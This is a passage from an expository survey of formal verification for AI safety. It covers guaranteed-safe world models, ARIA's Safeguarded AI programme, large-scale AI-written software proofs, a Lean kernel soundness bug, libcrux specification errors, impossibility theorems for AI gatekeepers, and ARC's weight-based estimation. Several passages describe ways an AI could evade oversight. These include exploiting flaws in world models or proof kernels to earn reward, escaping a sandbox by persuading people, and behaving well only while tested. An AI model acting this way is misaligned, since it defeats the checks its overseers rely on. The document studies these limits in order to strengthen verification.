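For the formula to hold, ε has to bound the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far, a condition the footnote omits. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model makes its only error at the first step or the second. The chance of an error is ½ at each step, so the formula gives a ¼ probability of two correct steps, but the true probability is 0. Without the condition, the probability of n correct steps is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε. For the robot, this lowers the figure for one shift only slightly, from 97.2% to 97.1%.

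Finding a trustworthy value for ε is much harder. Engineers could compare a model's predictions with past events, but an AI that searches for effective plans may exploit the model's errors, as a policy can exploit errors in a reward model. Errors could then be far more common in use than in the test data.

One way to reduce errors is to make the world model less specific. Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The robot's model, for example, might let people walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. But if the model also had to allow for someone sprinting out from behind any shelf, the robot might never be able to move.

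### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but it didn't cover the physical landing or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money.

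Dickson also thinks the most serious dangers are too complicated to model. To predict exactly whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate it inside a human body, perhaps for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

A complete set of physical rules would still need data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent several years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same level of detail, a map of a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

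Finally, it is hard to check that a machine matches the one described in a proof. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser could check every line of a proof that it can't make dangerous viruses and still not know whether the machine they bought has the circuits the proof describes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out which system is answering.

One defender replied that Dickson had criticised a much harder task than the one proposed. A synthesiser could come with a proof that it will not make certain known pathogens, which wouldn't require simulating the human body. That guarantee is far more realistic, although it doesn't cover any other pathogens.

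Steve Omohundro, whose earlier paper with Max Tegmark was one of Dickson's main targets, is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which answers some of these objections. It argues that:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- The most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for them, it is predictable enough for an accurate model.
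- Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The argument about planning is weaker than it looks, because an AI planning to shut down a power grid has to predict only the effects of its own plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's predictions might also be in a form that people can't read or use in a proof. The point about explicit beliefs is right, and such beliefs give people a list of things to check. But the beliefs could still be false, and Dickson's examples suggest that people couldn't check beliefs about a virus or a brain any time soon.

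Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs but not with building models of the world, at least until it was far more capable than human experts. The first part of this forecast has come true, most clearly so far in software, which is much easier to model.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that leading AI models could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that lets a system act only if someone can verify that it is safe.

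In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA ended its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants.

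Ammann, the programme's director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million intended for machine learning went into tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. The tools would also store and check objects such as barrier certificates. Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely than before, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

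Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used private wires for some connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The idea had a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software withstood long attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

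A verified firewall would be useful, but it is a much narrower goal than the original one. It could keep attackers, including those using AI, out of a power station, but it would guarantee nothing about an AI that the station's owners had put in charge. The programme still hopes to cover such systems later, and its possible applications include verified controllers for energy and transport.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to read those carefully even if nobody reads the proofs, so the programme is funding tools that point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also lists as unsolved Dickson's last problem, which is how to give someone who receives a proof from another organisation good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

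### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Formal verification suits software because the world model can mostly describe a computer, and a processor's manual defines what each instruction does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

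The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and records any that make it crash. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to part of the library. Anthropic and Theorem used these tests as follows:

1. Convert a fuzz test automatically into a formal statement that the program handles every input under 64 MB without crashing.
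2. Have Claude write a proof of the statement for Rocq, the proof assistant that Murray used for robustness certificates.
3. If there is a bug that makes the statement false, have Claude fix it and try again.

A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs of this size, because their number has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points. "No crash" means that the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check.

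The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs. The Russian news site OpenNET gives more detail in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

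Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but nobody has to, because Rocq checks them. People do have to understand the limits of what Claude proved:

- The property says little about whether the results are right. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy it.
- A proof covers only what the program does from its entry point. Another application might call the same library in a way that the fuzz test never does.
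- Inputs of 64 MB or more are outside the proofs.
- The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which need different instructions.
- The proofs rely on a mathematical model of Linux, and the real operating system may behave differently.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for the format. This is a stronger result than proving only that the code doesn't crash.

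Anthropic and Theorem chose to verify compiled programs instead of source code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted, unlike in the secunet project described at the start. However, each proof applies to only one compiled program, so recompiling the library for another processor requires a new proof.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library built into it. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, so people writing the model have more chances to make a mistake.

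### Why these proofs don't cover a model's weights

A language model consists of an ordinary program and a very large file of weights. The program reads the weights, multiplies and adds, and prints the result. Almost everything that distinguishes a helpful model from a dangerous one is in the weights.

A proof like Anthropic's could show that the program never crashes, whatever file it reads. The proof would hold equally for the weights of a helpful model, the weights of a model trained to deceive people, and a file of random numbers, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. The 64 MB limit would also have to be lifted, because the weights of a model with 300 billion parameters take up about 600 GB at two bytes each, more than 9,000 times as much.

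To prove something about a particular set of weights, a researcher needs a property of the network's outputs, stated as a formula, and a verifier that can handle a network of that size. Nobody has a formula for "harmful", and language models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verifier competition.

The difference is partly due to design. Programmers usually write each part of a library for a purpose, and a proof can follow the same structure. For example, one function checks the length of a message so that the next can copy it safely. Training produces weights without any such structure for a proof to follow, and without a record of why a particular weight is 0.0213 rather than 0.0214.

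Software proofs can still contribute to AI safety indirectly. For example, an AI might run inside a container meant to keep it off the internet. A proof about the container's code could rule out some ways of escaping, however untrustworthy the AI is, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone to let it out.

### Two bugs outside lean-zip's proofs

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean without human help. One of its main theorems states that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. This is a useful property, but it has gaps. Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it as well. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker can send a file that no compressor would ever make.

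*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library. The tester removed all the theorems and documentation, so that an agent running Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. After 105.8 million test runs, it had found two bugs, neither of which was a memory error in lean-zip's own code.

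One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file includes a record of the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. lean-zip's developers had not proved any theorems about the archive-reading code.

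The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but it calculates the sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 when they reach 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Like the rounding errors in neural networks, this bug arises because the computer's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic.

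The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared. lean-zip's theorems remained true, because they describe what the code computes if the runtime works. In an earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, testers similarly found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

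A bug in the proof checker is potentially worse than one in the runtime, because it can make the theorems themselves false. Lean checks every step of every proof with a small program called the kernel. In July 2026, the researcher Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof.

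The disproof demonstrated a flaw in the kernel. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a malicious program running inside Lean could make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another. Brossard used this flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Since anything follows from a false statement, an attacker could have "proved" any safety property in the same way.

Lean also listed no unproved assumptions for these proofs. The audit of 44 Lean proofs described at the start found 19 that used a placeholder, which appears in Lean's list of assumptions. A proof that exploited the kernel would have passed a check of that list.

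Another researcher identified the cause three days after Kumar published the disproof, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, submitted a correction the same day. Anyone with older proofs can recheck them with the corrected kernel. Besides a cleverly written proof, the exploit required the victim to run the attacker's program, for instance while building a downloaded project.

People who plan to train AI on proof checkers have particular reason to worry about such flaws. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple said that a kernel is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in every case. This holds only if the kernel is sound. Rewarding an AI for each accepted proof also rewards it for finding flaws in the kernel, and de Moura said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

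### Errors in libcrux's specification

libcrux is a cryptography library by Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software. Early in February 2026, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that two recent bugs in libcrux had been in unverified code. One was in a substitute for a processor instruction that some machines lack. Bhargavan had written it himself and tested it only on machines that never used it. The other was in a wrapper around code from HACL*, an older verified library. Nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, he wrote.

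HACL*'s record supports his general point. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added about 1,800 lines of unverified code, just over 1% of the total. Most of the bugs that users found over nine years were in the unverified code. The developers also twice found errors in the specifications.

In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, reported three more errors. All were in libcrux's version of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers.

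One error was in the specification for decompressing numbers. The standard turns a d-bit number y into 3329y/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the denominator before it divides and rounds down:

(3329y + 2^(d−1))/2^d

The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the opposite operation, where the denominator is 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software states that the two disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

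The second error was in the specification for encryption. ML-KEM converts lists of numbers into another form to multiply them faster, and has to convert them back before adding them to ordinary lists. The specification left out one of these conversions.

In both cases the program was right and the specification was wrong. The prover didn't catch the errors because libcrux's build settings made it assume the relevant results. Trying to prove those results would have exposed the mistake, because the program doesn't match the specification and no sound prover could have accepted a proof that it does. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that completing the proofs would only have shown that the program matched a wrong definition.

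The third error was in a proof, which included a false supporting statement that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the one-bit case. The prover would have rejected it, but the file was on a list of slow files that, by default, the prover accepts without checking.

| Defect | Where it was | How it relates to the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip crashes on a false file size | Archive reader | No theorem covered this code |
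| Lean reserves too little memory | Lean's runtime | The proofs assumed that it worked |
| libcrux gives wrong results on some processors | Substitute for a processor instruction | Unverified |
| libcrux prepares a key twice | Wrapper around HACL* | Unverified |
| Wrong rounding and a missing conversion | Specification of ML-KEM | The prover never compared the program with it |
| 12-bit numbers "fit into one bit" | Proof for ML-KEM | The prover accepted it without checking |

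Bhargavan's statement about verified code therefore holds if "verified" means that a prover has checked the proof. But Cryspen's list of verified files marked the file with the false statement "yes" for correctness, while a comment in that file described the checking as lax. Bhargavan also wrote that every proposed change has to pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the whole project and found no automated process that ever turned on the check for slow files.

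The two companies were in a bitter dispute by then. Symbolic Software said that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed corrections, then adopted them four days later. It also complained that Bhargavan had ignored its most serious findings. One was that a counter in another Cryspen library returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which could let an attacker forge messages. Bhargavan described libcrux as a young library that Cryspen had not yet fully released, and said the company was rewriting its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

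### Stating what a proof covers

Alperen Keles is otherwise optimistic about verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) proposes that developers instead state which properties they proved, what they proved them about, and everything they had to trust. For Anthropic's proofs, the trusted parts include the models of the processor and of Linux, which someone still has to validate.

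Keles points out that a bug report is easy for a person to check, because it contains an input that makes the program fail. A proof makes a claim about every input, so one mistake in a definition can invalidate the whole claim. When verification took experts years, readers could assume that nobody would spend so long on a trivial property, and other researchers examined the result closely. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, far more than those researchers can read.

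Attempting a proof can be valuable even when nobody fully trusts the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise some of the company's agent software, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the software is correct. Each correction can be judged separately by running the program, but to decide whether the remaining code is right, someone still has to compare the model's Lean definitions with what the software is supposed to do.

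## Theorems on what no verifier can certify

Rocq accepted Claude's proofs that 123 libraries don't crash, but no system could settle the same question correctly for every possible program. Theorems of this kind are the best support for the strongest reading of the claim, that every precisely specified safety method must have a flaw. They describe three different limits:

- Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case.
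- Other questions are decidable, because a program could check every possibility, but the check would take too long.
- Behaviour alone leaves some questions open, because two systems can pass the same tests and act differently elsewhere.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is undecidable, which means no program can always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Suppose such a program, D, existed. Someone could then write a program G that takes another program's code and runs D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If D outputs yes, G runs forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own code, D's output is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

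Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a short version of the argument. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a safe. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that does the following:

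1. Run M on w without doing anything visible.
2. If M stops, open the safe.

The new program opens the safe exactly when M stops on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but proofs about some individual programs are still possible. A program with no instruction for opening the safe never opens it, and anyone who reads the code can confirm this. Programmers can also write software in a form that makes proofs easier, for example by using only loops that repeat a fixed number of times.

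Rice's theorem also requires that programs can run for any length of time with unlimited memory. A network with fixed weights that reads a bounded input and performs a fixed number of steps always stops. On a real computer it has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that writes and runs its own programs without a time limit.

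### The gatekeeper's rulebooks

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry must come with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a computer can check in finite time. For each of three rules, the table shows whether every program that satisfies the rule can have a certificate, and whether every program that violates it can.

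| Rule | Every violation | Every case of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A certificate that a program opens the safe need only state how many steps the program takes to do so. If every program that never opens the safe also had a certificate, the gatekeeper could search for both kinds of certificate at once until it found one. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

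Even violations of the secrecy rule can lack a certificate. For example, a program might publish 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, first run M on w and publish 0 only if M stops. The two reports differ, which violates the rule, exactly when M never stops, and no form of finite evidence can establish that in every such case.

Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover exactly the behaviour that a finite record can establish and later events can't undo. They can cover "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not claims of the form "never" or "always eventually". The result closely follows the older Rice–Shapiro theorem, and Pérez-Acle credits the construction with the safe to Alfonseca and colleagues.

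Another part of the paper shows how to write, for any sound gatekeeper, a safe program that it can't approve. The program, q, searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the gatekeeper had such a certificate, q would open the safe and the certificate would be false. A sound gatekeeper therefore has none, so q searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is only a constant amount longer than the gatekeeper's checking code. A stronger gatekeeper that assumes the original is sound could approve q, but someone could then write a new safe program that the stronger one can't approve.

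The strongest reading of the claim is therefore true, in a limited sense, for gatekeepers that judge unrestricted programs. Each gatekeeper fails to approve some safe program, and anyone who has the gatekeeper's code can write that program. This failure makes the gatekeeper less useful but doesn't let anything dangerous through.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running it for 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. These results are little evidence about a capable AI trying to get past the gatekeeper, because the AI could delay its harmful action for as long as it liked.

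### Compliance that is easy to check

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification also fails when a case contains too much information. Each case x consists of an input, the system's output and a written policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The theorem states that for any sound proof system there is a limit beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

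P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof supposes that the system can prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of one such statement for a given n, and print the x in that statement. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to store n. For large n this is less than n, so x has a complexity below n and the proved statement is false.

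This is Chaitin's incompleteness theorem from 1974 with P(x) added. The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The proof system can't establish that x is complex, but checking compliance doesn't require knowing that.

Suppose a warehouse robot's policy is to move at no more than one metre a second, and a case contains a million random bits of camera data and a chosen speed of 0.4 metres a second. The case's complexity is probably about a million bits. A typical proof system could never prove that, but checking compliance only requires comparing 0.4 with 1. A program can usually decide whether one recorded output complies with a clear policy, and whenever a program can decide compliance, a single verifier can certify every compliant case.

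Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case instead of relying on a general verifier. If the limit existed, this wouldn't avoid it. Hasan defines a verifier as a system that accepts a case when a proof exists, so a case that the system can't prove has no proof to attach.

### Answers that take too long

Time limits make all three of Pérez-Acle's rules decidable. If a rule applies only to the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it breaks the rule. However, no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code, wait for the verdict and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict that arrives well before step T is wrong. The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, an older result that programs can solve more problems when they have more time.

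The same argument applies to machines with finite memory. A device with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and an always-correct checker may need roughly that many steps for some programs. The argument does not apply to a fixed network that is too small to run the checker inside itself, but such a network may have too many inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

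*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) considers policies that read m bits and so have 2ᵐ possible inputs. A policy's error rate is the share of these inputs on which it causes harm. The main theorem is that deciding whether the error rate is below a threshold of about 2⁻ᵐ is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here can be an input on which the policy causes harm.

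The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that causes harm on any assignment that makes the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every assignment, and checking that is known to be coNP-complete. Even one assignment that makes the formula false gives an error rate of at least 2⁻ᵐ, so a checker that can certify error rates below 2⁻ᵐ would detect it. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness theorem is much the same result, but it concerns whether a violation exists rather than whether the system is safe.

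Yao applies the theorem to practical requirements, such as fewer than one failure in a billion uses. The proof doesn't cover such requirements, because one false assignment produces an error rate above one in a billion only if the formula has fewer than 30 variables, and a computer can try every assignment of a formula that small. For a requirement of one in a million, three million random tests without a failure give about 95% confidence that the requirement is met. Yao answers that a capable AI may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails. That is a good reason to distrust an average error rate, but it is a separate argument from the theorem.

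Two of Yao's other results depend on doubtful assumptions:

- *Safe policies are extremely rare.* Yao counts 2^(2ᵐ) possible yes-or-no functions of m bits and assumes that only one is safe. If answering "yes" is harmful for just one input, half of the functions are safe. The same count would also suggest that a program for adding numbers is almost impossible to find, since only one function gives all the right sums.
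- *Robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero,* so a random choice of weights would almost never produce one. The warehouse robot's network, max(0, 3d − 0.3), is a counterexample if the only harmful output is a speed above three metres a second. The robot's top speed is 2.7, and changing either or both of the numbers 3 and 0.3 by up to 0.1 keeps it below 3.

The hardness result applies to networks of fixed size with bounded inputs. But like Katz and colleagues' theorem, it concerns the worst case, so it can't show that any particular network is hard to verify.

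### The alignment-certification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines several of these limits. Each system has an alignment score from 0 to 1, and a verifier decides whether the score is high enough. The trilemma states that no verifier can be:

- sound, so that it certifies only aligned systems
- general, so that it certifies every aligned system and covers all possible inputs
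- tractable, so that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system

Agarwal gives three arguments that a verifier can't be sound, general and tractable at once. Each argument assumes two of these properties and rules out the third. The three conclusions are logically equivalent, because each denies that a verifier can have all three properties, so one valid argument is enough to establish them all.

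The argument against tractability is valid if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. It relies on Katz and colleagues' theorem for ordinary networks and on Rice's theorem for transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited room to write out their reasoning. Limiting the inputs to a fixed range doesn't remove the difficulty, since the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas already have inputs between 0 and 1. But this hardness result is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how much time is needed for one fixed network.

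Agarwal's argument against generality starts from the fact that swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. It assumes that the original and swapped networks can differ in alignment, which contradicts another condition of the theorem, that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The evidence offered for a difference comes from systems that behave the same only in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Two networks with the same outputs for every input could not differ in this way.

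The argument against soundness assumes that a fast verifier only tests the system on a limited number of inputs. Another system could give the same outputs on those inputs and misbehave on others, and the verifier would give both systems the same verdict. This limits what testing can certify, and it is the same problem as the SmartVault's two reporters, which agree on all the training data. The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights. For example, the straight-line proof that y ≤ 3 covered infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

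Cryptographic results imply that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find some kinds of hidden behaviour in a finished network, even by reading the weights.

Agarwal acknowledges that each of the three barriers was already known. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites both Agarwal and Yao to argue that nobody can certify alignment across open-ended conditions. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

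### Restricting the systems and answering "unknown"

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable set is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for small extension programs, admits only programs it can prove safe, and programmers learn to write programs that pass.

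How many safe models such restrictions reject depends on how crude the restrictions are. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit only programs with no instruction for the forbidden action" on every possible model of a small machine. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% for machines with three states to 47.3% for machines with five.

Neural network verifiers already make a similar compromise when they return "unknown" or run out of time. The trilemma doesn't rule out a sound and fast verifier that can't decide every case, and α,β-CROWN's 94% score in the 2026 competition shows that such a verifier can be useful. But no theorem guarantees that it can verify the systems people most want to deploy.

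Another restriction is to control the program while it runs. A sandbox can block the safe from opening, whatever the code does. A check of the code that is always correct may take as long as running it, so the sandbox is no slower in the worst case. Like the shields described earlier, it needs a precise description of the action to block.

### Compact proofs from explanations

A proof about a particular network can be much shorter if someone understands how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do.

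*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a researcher turns an explanation E of a network into a verifier V(θ, E), which reads the network's weights θ and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. If the explanation is unhelpful, the verifier has to try every input, which means about 16.8 million inputs for a network that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A good explanation might show that one part of the network finds the largest number and another copies it to the output, so that the proof can treat many inputs together.

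Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small leftover effects that no explanation accounts for. A proof must cover the case where these all push in the worst direction. For 1,000 errors of size 0.01, that means a total error of 10, although the typical total is only about 0.3 if their signs are random and independent.

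These transformers had a single layer and lacked some components that language models use. Gross and colleagues suggested that larger models might need typical-case estimates instead of worst-case proofs.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano developed the builder-breaker method, is trying to produce such estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates their purpose with a hypothetical model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

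*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's most developed estimator. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The estimator uses the weights of a particular MLP to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, without running it on any.

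The small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the basic idea. Let x1 and x2 be independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Each ReLU term therefore has an average of 1/√π, so the average of y is exactly 2/√π, or about 1.128.

In a deeper network, the numbers after the first ReLU no longer follow bell curves. The estimator therefore passes a list of statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how neurons vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders generally gives a better estimate for wide networks but takes more computation.

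For random weights and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, and the main experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the results were:

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling with the same computation |
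|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller squared error |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling when tracking four orders of cumulants |

The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. This took about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, which would usually include no such event.

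### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every kind of network. Its matching sampling principle states that each architecture has an estimator with the following property. For any weights, there is an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, that lets the estimator satisfy

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

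in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy of ordinary sampling, so with ε = 0.01 the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 random runs. The average is over many questions about the same network, because an explanation for a single question could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't defined formally. Roughly, this means that its estimates can't rely on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on 100 test inputs, an estimate of its average output based on sampling would be close to 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default estimate of 0 would adjust only for those 100 inputs, unless an explanation supported the same adjustment for others. This matters because a model might behave well only when tested.

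In practice, someone has to find the explanation. ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training, partly because it might be hidden in a finished network. Under a stronger version of the principle, finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the work of training. A proof checker rejects a bad certificate, but ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. A mistake in the recording program could therefore lead to a confident but wrong estimate.

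The estimates avoid the impossibility theorems by giving up a guarantee for each network. Wu and colleagues' error bound is an average over random weights, so someone who chose the weights deliberately could make the estimate badly wrong. Trained weights aren't random either, and how to handle trained networks is still an open problem. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained, but it had not solved even that case. ARC later wrote that it had no non-trivial example of structure in a network that it fully understood.

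Depth is a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimators. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reports that ordinary sampling beat their own weight-based estimator by a factor of 4.4. They had first believed the opposite because they misread a table, and they then switched to an improved form of sampling.

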